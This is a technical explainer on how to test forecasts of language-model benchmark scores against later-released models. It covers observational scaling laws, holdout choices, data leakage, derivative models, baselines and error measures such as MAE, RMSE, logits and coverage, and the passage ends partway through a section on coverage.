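# Testing cross-model capability predictions on language models released later

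## What the fits predict and why later models are the test

A cross-model capability prediction is an estimate of how well one language model will do on a test, based on the results of other language models. Researchers collect the scores of dozens or thousands of public models, fit a curve through them and use it to estimate the score of a model outside the collection. The curves usually fit the original models very well, but that doesn't show that they will hold for models released later.

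A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a benchmark score is usually the share that a model gets right. Among the benchmarks in this report, MMLU covers general knowledge, GSM8K consists of school maths problems, HumanEval consists of short programming tasks, and AIME is an American maths competition for school pupils. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns that researchers often report such scores as if they were abilities, although errors in the answer key or test questions leaked into the training data can distort them.

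Developers tend to release models in families whose members share a training recipe but differ in size. Meta's Llama-2 family, for instance, has models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Pretraining, the first stage of training, runs the network over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in this stage, usually estimated as 6 times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The smallest Llama-2 model was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

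Pretraining produces a base model. Post-training is everything developers do to that model before people use it, such as instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests and good replies) and reinforcement learning. The training compute figure excludes post-training, and this omission matters more for some benchmarks than for others. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared base models with the top scores of post-trained models at similar training compute. The base models came close to those top scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but were far below them on competition maths and on following instructions.

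### The observational scaling law

Older scaling laws apply within one model family. The logarithm of a model's error is roughly a linear function of the logarithm of its training compute, so one can extend the line to larger models. For scores that run from 0 to 1, an S-shaped curve replaces the line. In both cases, the slope and intercept apply only to that family, and few families have more than five model sizes to fit them on.

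Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to pool the families. They put a small set of abilities between compute and the score they wanted to predict. Families may differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, the hypothesis goes, but two models with the same abilities should get the same target score whichever family they come from. Three relations express this:

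B ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ log C + ν

E ≈ h σ(β · S + α)

B is a model's list of scores on standard benchmarks, and S is its short list of principal capability scores. The weights γ that connect them come from principal component analysis. This method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most across models. Each further sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. Ruan and colleagues applied the method to 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%, so three numbers per model nearly reproduce the eight scores.

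The components are fairly easy to interpret from their weights. In the conference version of the paper, the leading component, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability, has positive weights on all eight benchmarks, with the largest on GSM8K and MMLU. Their "reasoning" component gives maths and code the opposite sign to everyday common sense, and their "programming" component is mostly HumanEval. The 97% figure is easy to over-interpret because the collection spans a nearly 50,000-fold range of training compute, from models that barely beat guessing to the best open models of early 2024, and most benchmarks rise together over such a range. The figure also describes only the benchmarks in the table and does not measure accuracy on a new target.

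In the middle relation, C is training compute, and θ and ν are specific to each model family. A tenfold increase in compute raised the leading component by 0.52 among Llama-2 models but by only 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. Straight lines fitted well in all twelve families that Ruan and colleagues plotted. The Llama-2 fit was perfect to two decimals, but it is based on three models.

The last relation predicts E, the error on the target benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights β set how much each ability counts for this target, and α shifts the curve horizontally. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The factor h, which the fit must keep between 0.8 and 1, caps the error. This gives accuracy, 1 − E, a floor of 1 − h for tasks where even a weak model gets some answers right. In most of the fits, h was 1. Because β, α and h do not depend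 on the model family, a fit on some families can make predictions for others.

An example shows the machinery at work. For GSM8K, with a prompt that contains eight worked solutions, Ruan and colleagues published this formula for the number that goes into σ to give accuracy:

5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

The inputs exclude GSM8K itself, since including it would make the task trivial. The scores of the smallest Llama-2 model add up to −1.64, which σ converts to a predicted accuracy of 16%. The scores of the largest add up to 0.42, which gives a predicted accuracy of 60%.

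Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model from a family trained partly on machine-written text. Its training compute was about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a quarter of the smallest Llama-2 model's, yet its benchmark scores yield a prediction of 69%. A Llama-2 model with Phi-2's compute would get a prediction of 6%, and would need more than fifty times as much compute to reach 69%. Part of that gap arises because, as Ruan and colleagues note, the compute figure omits the compute used to generate the training text. Even so, compute and benchmark scores can lead to very different predictions for the same model.

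Kearns doubts that the components are abilities, arguing that size dominates benchmark results so strongly that the leading component becomes a proxy for it. Kearns also argues that the components overfit the benchmarks used to derive them, so they generalize poorly to others. The first problem matters less for forecasting, since a proxy for size may still predict results. Overfitting is more worrying because the benchmark being predicted is deliberately excluded from the inputs. Kearns's alternative model, which separates size from ability and allows for measurement error, predicted held-out benchmarks more accurately.

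### Compute, scores or dates

Predictions of this sort differ in what one has to know about the new model, and a test has to respect the difference.

Zhang and colleagues use training compute as the only input. They fit a capability boundary, a curve meant to lie above 98% of post-trained models at each level of training compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives 83% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval and 54% on hard competition maths. A developer with a set compute budget can use such a curve to estimate how well a model could score before training it. But the curve requires a compute figure, and Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that this figure is no longer public for most frontier models. They add that extrapolating from an existing family's compute trend misses the advances in method that later families bring,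 so the predictions will tend to be too low.

Ruan and colleagues predict a new model's score on a target benchmark from its scores on other benchmarks. Their second relation, which involves compute, only labels the horizontal axis in familiar units. Readers evidently missed this, because in July 2024 the authors clarified that their predictions rest on benchmark results instead of training compute. The method therefore works for models such as GPT-4, whose compute is secret. But someone must already have trained the model and tested it on the other benchmarks, so the method cannot predict what next year's best model will score. It can save a laboratory from running an expensive agent benchmark, on which the model has to carry out a task over many steps.

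*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) takes the conditional approach further by using whatever scores each model has to fill the gaps in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks that is more than three quarters empty. The paper concedes that the observational scaling law is better for predicting a stronger model's scores from weaker models alone, when the table contains no comparable model.

The remaining input is release date, which anyone can know or assume and which serves as a proxy for both growing compute and improving methods. Pimpale and colleagues fit a straight line from release date to a general measure of ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the target benchmark. The measure is either the leading principal component or a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. This approach can be used to make predictions about next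 year's best model, but it can't distinguish between two models released on the same day.

Pimpale and colleagues also compared the inputs on 38 models, each time fitting on earlier releases and predicting later ones. The typical error (root mean square) was 6.8 percentage points from the leading component, 8.0 from Elo, 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date. Scores and ratings did better because they are measurements of the same model whose result is being predicted. Release date did badly partly because the test included small models. When they scored only frontier models and made the predictions through a general measure of ability, release date predicted better than compute.

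### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024 and invited applications to test its successor, o3, that December, according to the survey *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI did not disclose the details. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 users see the answer and the number of hidden tokens, but not the chain of thought.

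The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it maths, coding and logic problems with checkable answers but no worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded those with a correct final answer and the required format. The training algorithm then compared each attempt's reward with the average for that problem and adjusted the network to make the better attempts more likely. During 10,400 training steps, the attempts grew much longer and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

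Pretraining compute did not change during this. A curve with pretraining compute as its only input therefore predicts the same score for the model before and after, and must miss one of the two results by at least 31 points. A capability boundary can account for such a jump only if some of the models it was fitted to had learned this way.

For score-based predictions, the consequence is less clear. If reinforcement learning raises scores on the input benchmarks and the target in the same proportion as before, the model moves along the existing curve and the prediction still holds. If the target score rises faster, the prediction will be too low. For example, the formula Ruan and colleagues published for AgentBoard, a set of agent tasks, predicts a success rate of about 59% for a model with perfect scores on all seven input benchmarks. This limit did not matter for the models of 2023, but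 a model that had mastered the input benchmarks and kept improving at agent tasks would exceed the formula's predictions.

### Why a good fit is not a forecast

All three relations in the observational scaling law use numbers estimated from existing models. A forecast assumes these numbers will also hold for later models, which the fit cannot test. The 77 base models behind the 97% figure were all released by May 2024 and, as base models, none had been through the reinforcement learning used to make reasoning models. Their scores therefore can't be used to tell how a new training recipe would change the link between compute and ability or between ability and a target. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested mostly basic prompting and that their assumptions leave out leaked test questions and differences in efficiency within a model family.

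Even when the recipe stays the same, two curves can both fit the data and still give different predictions beyond it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted a straight line in log compute and a flattening S-curve to two reinforcement learning runs up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The curves diverged only after step 200. The run on maths problems kept closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The quality of the fit at step 200 would not have shown which curve to trust for which run.

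Researchers' choices add to the problem. They have to choose the benchmarks, the number of components and the cutoff between models for fitting and models for checking, and they usually do so while they can see the results. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value because the usual cutoff left too little to predict. Both decisions are sensible and openly reported, but they gave the models held back for checking some influence on the method.

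Models released later have had no such influence, and they use any new recipes developers have adopted since. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of recipe could raise the scores attainable at a given compute. Too many later models would then score above the boundary, and it would need to be refitted. In May 2024, four months before OpenAI released o1, Ruan and colleagues published their formulas, including the coefficients, as predictions for future models.

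## Choosing which models to hold out

Checking a forecast about future models takes months, so most researchers run a quicker test on models they already have. They hold out some models, fit the curve to the rest and compare its predictions with the held-out models' scores. Their choice of which models to hold out affects what the test can show.

A random holdout selects the test models by chance. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) fitted on a random 75% of its models, tested on the other 25% and repeated the draw 100 times. Both groups then come from the same years, the same families and the same range of ability. A random holdout therefore tests whether a curve can predict a missing score, such as that of an existing model that nobody has run on a particular benchmark. This is an easy task, since a curve fitted to the 7 and 70 billion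 parameter Llama-2 models should have little trouble with the 13 billion one.

Leaving out a whole family removes that help. The test then checks the observational scaling law's assumption that the curve will work for a developer whose training recipe played no part in the fit. The tester must also decide what counts as a family. Ruan and colleagues list CodeLlama separately from Llama-2, but Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama-2 further on code, so leaving out only Llama-2 would keep closely related models in the fit.

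In a strength holdout, researchers fit a predictor to weaker or smaller models and test it on stronger or larger ones. This shows whether results from the weaker models are enough to predict those of the stronger ones. The answer matters for the debate over "emergent" abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. If a curve fitted to models that barely beat guessing predicts where scores will rise sharply, the ability was more predictable than it seemed.

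In a release-date holdout, researchers fit the prediction method on all models released before a cutoff date and test it on models released afterwards, so any recipe that developers invented after the cutoff appears only among the test models. This shows how well the method would have done if someone had used it on that date. But a single cutoff gives only one result, which depends on what developers happened to release in the following months.

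A rolling test repeats the prediction over successive periods to see whether the method keeps working. Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a capability boundary to each of the first three periods and scored it on the next, counting only later models whose training compute fell within the earlier period's range. This restriction separates the effect of time from the effect of scale, because a miss cannot come from extending the curve to larger models. It also excludes any new model trained with more compute than all the earlier ones, which is often the model a forecaster cares about most.

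### A strength holdout is not a forecast

Ruan and colleagues usually set their cutoff at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of the smallest Llama-2 model. That gave them 47 models to fit and 30 to test. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-4B used about 5.8 × 10²² FLOP and went into the fitting set, while Meta's LLaMA-65B used about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP and went into the test set. But LLaMA came out in 2023 and Qwen1.5 in 2024, so the prediction for LLaMA-65B drew on a model released the following year.

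At least five of the 47 fitted models belong to families from 2024, while the test set includes the largest BLOOM model, from 2022. Suppose a new training method had changed the link between general benchmarks and the target in late 2023. Both sides of the cutoff would then include models from before and after the change, so the fit would already partly reflect it. The predictions could do well on this test even if the same prediction method, applied in mid-2023, would have failed.

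Compute doesn't reliably rank these models by strength. BLOOM, in the test set, scores 31% on MMLU, while Qwen1.5-4B, in the fitting set, scores 57%. Qwen1.5-4B also beats LLaMA-65B on HumanEval, 26% to 23%. Phi-2, also in the fitting set, scores 49% on HumanEval, compared with 30% for the largest Llama-2 model. For programming at least, the test required less extrapolation than the compute figures suggest.

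Ruan and colleagues checked that their results did not depend on the choice of cutoff by varying the test set from 60% of the models to 5%. For the emergent tasks, they also tried splitting the models by accuracy on the task itself. In seven of eight such comparisons on those tasks, three principal capability scores gave clearly lower overall error than training compute or model size. This is good evidence that benchmark scores are better inputs than compute. However, none of the splits used dates, so they don't show how well the method works on models trained with new recipes.

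Ruan and colleagues could not split models by compute for the agent benchmarks, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish it. Instead, they held out the top 10% of models on each of the two benchmarks, including GPT-4 on both and Claude 2 on one. Their collection for the two benchmarks had 27 models in total, so each test set had at most three.

Splitting on the target score also biases the test. Every benchmark result contains some luck, and the top models are more likely to have scores inflated by it. Predictions based on other benchmarks will tend to fall below those scores even if nothing about the models has changed. Splitting by release date avoids this problem because the date does not depend on the score.

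Extrapolation to larger models has a longer history. Ruan and colleagues credit David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) with fitting compute curves to public models from several families, even though the families differ in efficiency. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) tried two kinds of extrapolation on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. Its predictor used inputs such as the model's family, its size and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Trained on prompts with up to two examples and tested on prompts with three, it explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. Extrapolating to the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models was much harder.

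It also matters whether the target is a single task or an average of many, because a method's error on an average is a poor guide to its error on any one task. Ruan and colleagues predicted average performance on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of the more difficult BIG-bench tasks, reasonably well from training compute alone, although compute had predicted individual tasks badly. They suggest that averaging removed much of the noise.

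### How much the split changes the error

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured the effect of the split directly. They compared 11 methods for estimating a new model's score on a whole benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions and the full results of older models. This is a narrower problem than predicting one benchmark from others. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. One was ImageNet, an image recognition test, so not all the models were language models.

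They ran every method on the random 75/25 split and on a second split, where they fitted on the weakest half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points for five of the methods.

| Method | Random split, 50 questions | Weak to strong, 50 questions | Weak to strong, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the sampled answers | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
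| Regression on the sampled answers | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response model (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The plain average ignores the older models, so the choice of split hardly affects it. The regression uses the older models to learn how answers to the sampled questions relate to the full score. This cut the error by more than a third on the random split but nearly tripled it on the strong models. Sampling more questions barely helped the regression, which was still off by 11 points with 200 questions, while the plain average was off by 2. The larger sample would have reduced sampling noise, so most of the remaining error must come from a relation that held among weak models but failed among strong ones.

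AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses the older models more cautiously. For each question, it predicts whether the new model will answer correctly from how the older models did on that question. It then computes

estimate = a + (1 − n/N) · (p₁ − p₀)

where a is the new model's accuracy on the n sampled questions, N is the number of questions in the benchmark, p₀ is the average prediction for the sampled questions and p₁ the average prediction for the rest. Suppose a model gets 60% on 50 questions out of 1,000, and the predictions average 55% for those 50 and 58% for the others. The sample was apparently a little hard, and the estimate rises to about 62.9%. If the older models' results carry no information about the new one, the correction is close to zero and the plain average remains. This explains why AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks in the weak-to-strong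 test, though by only 13% on average.

A new model can be hard to predict even without a record score if it fails on different questions from its predecessors. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured how often a new model and the older ones got the same questions right or wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Two models with 80% accuracy agree on 68% of questions if their mistakes are independent. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to full agreement, their similarity is 0.5. For almost every method except the plain average, prediction errors grew as similarity fell. This included AIPW, because its correction becomes less useful for an unfamiliar model.

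*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) found much the same on seven datasets. When the older models came from the bottom 50% or 70% and the test models from the top 30%, the plain average of a random sample beat every method except AIPW on both error measures and both ranking measures.

Both papers split the models by target score, so that every test model was stronger than every model used for fitting. Their figures should therefore not be read as the expected error of a release-date holdout, which usually includes many models no stronger than the older ones because developers keep releasing small models. Low error on these models can hide a large error on the few stronger ones, so it is worth reporting the two groups separately.

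### Leaks across the cutoff

Even with a release-date holdout, information about the later models can get into the fit, usually during data preparation. Principal component analysis subtracts each benchmark's average and then finds the weights, and both depend on which models are in the table. If the later models are included, their scores help define the abilities that the researcher then uses to predict them.

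Filling in missing scores creates the same problem. Ruan and colleagues first fill each gap with the benchmark's average. They then compute the leading component, replace each filled-in value with the one that component implies, and repeat until the values settle. If the table included later models, an old model's filled-in score would partly depend on their scores. Ruan and colleagues avoided this by computing the averages, weights and filled-in values from the fitting set and applying the same transformation to the test set. Fewer than 1% of their scores were missing. In a mostly empty table, like the one in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, including later models when filling the gaps could do far more damage.

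Another leak occurs when researchers choose settings, such as the number of components, after seeing the later scores. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* compared a strict test, which used only training data to choose settings and decide when to stop training, with two looser versions in which 10% of the test data was available. The predictions could improve greatly in the looser versions. Researchers can avoid this leak by choosing settings with an earlier cutoff. For a test that starts in July 2024, they can fit on models up to March, choose the settings that work best on April to June, and then refit on everything up to June. They should look at the later scores only after these steps, because changing the settings after that turns the test set into training data.

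Some ability scales change after the fact. The Chatbot Arena rating of a 2023 model can shift once people have compared the model with ones from 2025. A researcher who uses today's ratings to reconstruct a 2023 forecast is therefore using information that was not available then. The same is true of any index that its publisher recalculates as new models arrive. The safest input is a copy saved before the cutoff. Ruan and colleagues recorded the dates of their copies, which were 2 February 2024 for the Elo ratings, which they did not use for predictions, and 6 May 2024 for the main leaderboard.

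The date on a leaderboard entry may not be the model's release date, because leaderboards may also record when the file was uploaded or the model was evaluated. If someone uploads a copy of a 2023 model in 2025, the upload date makes it look like a new model, and a curve fitted to the original will predict the copy very well. A similar error occurs if nobody evaluated an old model until 2025 and the evaluation date is used as its release date. Testers should use the date on which the developer first made that version available and, for a model built on another, also record the base model's date.

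### Many models from one base

Choosing held-out models by release date does not exclude derivatives, which people make by further training someone else's base model. A derivative may be a new release, but it relies on the base model's older pretraining. In the data of Zhang, Jin and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3-8B has 167 derivatives in the first period, 113 in the second, 156 in the third and 197 in the fourth. Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023, still has 13 in early 2025.

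The first period thus contains 167 derivatives of Llama-3-8B to fit the curve to, and the next period contains 113 more to test it on. The curve could predict those well and fail on every new base model, yet still have a respectable average error. The problem is particularly clear for a curve that uses only training compute, because all 633 derivatives have the same compute figure, about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. They provide a lot of information about one point on the curve and none about its slope.

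Derivatives also make the sample look larger than it is. They share the knowledge and the gaps of their base model, so if the curve is too low for one of them, it will probably be too low for many. Statisticians describe this with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise average:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of derivatives and ρ is the correlation between their prediction errors. With n = 197, the effective sample size is about 10 if ρ is 0.1 and about 2 if ρ is 0.5. Treating the 197 derivatives as independent would therefore make the error bar far too narrow.

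The correlation is not 1, because post-training can make a great difference. Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe a derivative of the small model Llama-3.2-1B that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on hard competition maths. The next best derivatives of that base reached 36% and 8%. They mention overfitting to the benchmarks and leaked questions as possible reasons for such spikes, but did not investigate this one. Many derivatives do help in estimating a capability boundary. If the boundary is right, about four of the 197 should exceed it. But we would learn from those four only about the best versions of one base model, and testing the next generation requires several new bases.

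A simple check is to average the errors within each base model, then across base models. To estimate the uncertainty, one can repeatedly draw whole groups of related models at random, instead of single models, and measure how much the average error varies. Results for derivatives of old base models should also appear separately from results for new base models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues do this for their newest maths results, plotting base families that were already on the leaderboard separately from new families.

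*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) checks whether one of its findings came from including closely related models. The paper uses results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that regularly adds problems, to predict how models will do on a later month's problems. The average error grew with the gap between the two months. When the paper merged its 28 models into 20 base families, the error still rose, from 0.082 at a gap of one month to 0.187 at twelve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The growth in error therefore did not come from counting some families several times. These figures cannot be carried over to new models, because the gap is between sets of problems and not between model releases.

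### Baselines

An average error of five points may be good on one benchmark but uninformative on another where all recent models score within five points of each other. Every test therefore needs simple baseline predictions made from the same older models with the same cutoff.

The simplest baseline is an average. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020) predicted a new system's result on each dataset as the mean result of the other systems, and found this a fairly strong baseline because it reflects how hard the dataset is. For later releases, the mean of the most recent period is a better choice than the mean of all older models. A capability boundary can be compared with a flat line, which ignores compute. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues scored their boundaries on the following period, the flat line missed the intended coverage by 3.6 percentage points on average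 and the S-curve by 2.2, so knowing the compute helped, but only by 1.4 points.

Forecasts of the best future score should be compared with the best score so far, which assumes no progress, and with a baseline that assumes steady progress, such as a straight line through earlier record scores. For a new member of a known family, the score of its closest predecessor is an obvious baseline. A method that uses several benchmark scores as inputs should also beat a curve that uses only training compute or model size, where those figures are public. Ruan and colleagues compared their method with both kinds of curve for their base models.

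If the new model already exists, another way to estimate its score is to run part of the target benchmark. In the weak-to-strong test by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, the plain average of 50 random questions was off by 4.6 points, and using 100 questions reduced the error to 3.1. A prediction from other benchmarks has to be about as accurate, or save enough money to justify a larger error, which is most plausible for expensive agent benchmarks. This comparison doesn't apply to forecasts made from planned compute or a future release date, because there is no model yet to answer the questions.

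## Scoring a forecast and reading the direction of its errors

Once the later models have scores, the tester has to summarize the predictions and results in a few numbers. Suppose a curve fitted to older models predicts the scores of five later ones on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column uses the logit scale, explained below.

| Model | Predicted | Observed | Signed error | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
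| A | 0.30 | 0.38 | +0.08 | +0.36 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.64 | +0.14 | +0.58 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 | +0.42 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 | −0.36 |

### Signed, absolute and squared errors

The signed error is the observed score minus the predicted score:

e = y − ŷ

A positive value means that the model did better than predicted, so the forecast was too low (underprediction). Some papers, including *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), subtract in the opposite order, so it's worth checking the convention before interpreting the sign.

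The mean signed error is the sum of the errors divided by the number of models, n:

mean signed error = (1/n) Σ e

The mean signed error for the five models is +0.058, so the forecasts were about 6 points too low on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a forecast that is 20 points too low for one model and 20 points too high for another has a mean signed error of zero.

The mean absolute error drops the signs before averaging:

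MAE = (1/n) Σ |e|

The mean absolute error here is 0.066. It shows the typical size of a miss but not its direction, so it should be reported with the mean signed error. When the two are almost equal, as here, nearly all of the error runs in one direction. But this sample has only five models. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the mean signed error runs from about −2 to +14 points, so the apparent underprediction could be chance.

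The root mean squared error squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root:

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ e²)

The RMSE is 0.081. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so model B accounts for 42% of the total absolute error but 60% of the total squared error. The Economics Network compares two forecasts with the same mean error and the same mean absolute error. Their mean squared errors are 2.57 and 7.43, and the second is higher because that forecast has a single miss of 7. The RMSE alone doesn't show whether the error comes from one large miss or many moderate ones.

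Some papers report the mean squared error without taking its square root. Ruan and colleagues do this, and their error for the five models is 0.0066. The square root is about 0.08, which corresponds to a typical miss of 8 points.

The mean squared error also splits into two useful parts:

mean squared error = (mean signed error)² + variance of the errors

In the example, the mean squared error is 0.0034 + 0.0032, so about half of it comes from a shift common to all the models. Raising every prediction by 0.058 would remove that half and reduce the RMSE to 0.057. The tester only knows the size of the shift after seeing the results, so the lower RMSE helps diagnose the error but doesn't measure the forecast's accuracy.

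Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, explains that neither measure is better in general. The RMSE suits errors that follow a normal distribution, and the MAE suits errors whose distribution has a sharper peak and more extreme values. A handful of later models is too few to show which distribution the errors follow, which is a good reason to publish every prediction and result as well as the averages.

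The choice of error measure can change which forecast scores better. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared a "statistician", who knew how the prices were generated and forecast the expected value each day, with a "pessimist", who always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). This happened because forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error, while forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and occasional price spikes had pulled the mean far above the median.

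Ruan and colleagues fit their curves by least squares, which estimates the mean. If a few later models do exceptionally well and most do not, such a curve can have a larger absolute error than a cruder one. Because of this kind of mismatch, Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either the scoring rule or the quantity they should forecast. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) likewise lists setting the criteria beforehand among the accepted principles of testing.

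### Why forecasts look better near the ceiling

A point of accuracy is harder to gain at 95% than at 50%. The logit scale allows for this by replacing a score p with the logarithm of its odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

error in logits = logit(y) − logit(ŷ)

The logit is the inverse of the logistic function σ in the observational scaling law. When that law's factor h is 1, as it was in most fits, the predicted score in logits is linear in the capability scores. A given gain in those scores then raises the prediction by the same number of logits at any level, but the number of points it adds varies widely with the level.

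If a model does 0.5 logits better than predicted, its score is 12 points above a prediction of 0.50 but less than 2 points above a prediction of 0.95. In the table, the forecast missed model A by 8 points and model E by 2, though both misses are 0.36 logits.

A benchmark near its ceiling can therefore make a poor forecast look good. Suppose a new training method makes every later model 0.5 logits better than predicted. The mean absolute error is an obvious 12 points on a benchmark where the predictions are all near 0.50, but only 2 points on one where they are near 0.95, so the forecast looks accurate there. Ruan and colleagues faced a similar problem with the arithmetic tasks and lowered their cutoff because many of the fitted models already had nearly perfect scores.

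The ceiling also distorts the direction of the errors. A prediction of 0.95 can be at most 5 points too low, but it can be up to 95 points too high. Averaging the errors of such predictions with those for weaker models pulls the mean signed error down and can hide a large underprediction elsewhere. Testers can avoid this by reporting errors separately for low, middle and high predictions.

A perfect score has an infinite logit, and a score of zero has a logit of minus infinity. Hodson describes the same difficulty with logarithms of river flow, where replacing zeros with a small positive number works if zeros are rare but fails as they become common. The size of the error also depends heavily on the replacement value. Recording a perfect score as 99.9% instead of 99.5% adds 1.6 logits to the error.

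Sampling error is also larger on the logit scale for scores near 100%. On a benchmark with 100 questions, the sampling error of a 95% score is about 2.2 points, or 0.46 logits. At 50% it is 5 points, but only 0.20 logits. If the five models had taken a test of this size, the miss for model E could easily be due to chance.

At the other end of the scale, the floor is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. A prediction of 0.30 is therefore only 7% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and Model A's result of 0.38 is 17%. On this rescaled range, the same 8-point miss is 1.08 logits instead of 0.36. Points are easier to understand, and logits make misses at different levels more comparable, so researchers should report both and state how they treated perfect scores and guessing.

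### Improvement over a baseline

The usual way to compare a forecast with a baseline is

improvement = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the baseline)

A value of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means the forecast is no better than the baseline, and a negative value means it is worse. A large improvement may just mean that the baseline was poor. Suppose the older models averaged 0.60 on this benchmark. Predicting 0.60 for all five later models gives a mean absolute error of 0.206, so the curve's improvement over that baseline is 68%. If each later model also has a predecessor in its family, and using the predecessor's score as the forecast gives a mean absolute error of only 0.05, the curve's improvement over this second baseline is −32%.

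Elaborate methods sometimes lose to simple ones. In disease forecasting, *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) found that a naive method had a lower absolute error than the model-based forecast one step ahead. The paper cites Gneiting's argument as an explanation, since the model-based forecast was optimal only for squared error.

The improvement also depends on the error measure. When Zhang and colleagues tested their S-shaped capability boundary on the following period's models, its coverage error was 39% lower than the flat line's, but its pinball loss was only 21% lower (both measures are defined below). The formula in their appendix gives the relative change in error, so a negative value there means an improvement.

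R², a familiar measure of fit, is an improvement over a peculiar baseline, the average of the test models' own scores:

R² = 1 − Σ e² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is that average, which nobody could have known in advance. For the five models, R² is 0.83. Without model A it drops to 0.43, although the RMSE stays at 0.081. The forecast is no worse for the remaining four models, but their scores are closer together, so the baseline does better. Ruan and colleagues preferred mean squared error because estimating the spread of the scores from a small test set adds noise to R². Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, propose dividing forecast errors by a mean absolute error from the data used for fitting, so that a few unusual test models cannot distort the denominator.

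### Coverage of a capability boundary

A capability boundary needs different measures because it should lie above nearly all models. A typical model may fall 20 points short of it without anything being wrong. What matters first is coverage, the share of later models at or below the boundary:

coverage error = (number of models at or below the boundary / n) − 0.98

If 8 of 100 later models exceed the boundary, coverage is 92% and the coverage error is −6 points. When later models do better than expected, the coverage error is negative, whereas the signed error is positive.

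The five predictions in the table are fairly good estimates of each model's score, but they would make a poor 98% boundary. Only model E scored below its prediction, so the coverage would be 20% and the coverage error −78 points.

Coverage error is also asymmetric. It can't exceed +2 points, because the target is 98% and coverage can't be more than 100%. At −2 points, 4% of models exceed the boundary, which is twice the intended share. Zhang and colleagues describe several of their results as "within 2 points", a range that includes everything from no models above the boundary to twice the intended share. Even a useless boundary drawn at a score of 100% for every level of compute would qualify, with an error of exactly +2.

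Chance adds further uncertainty. For n independent models and a correct boundary, the sampling error of the coverage is

√(0.98 × 0.02 / n)

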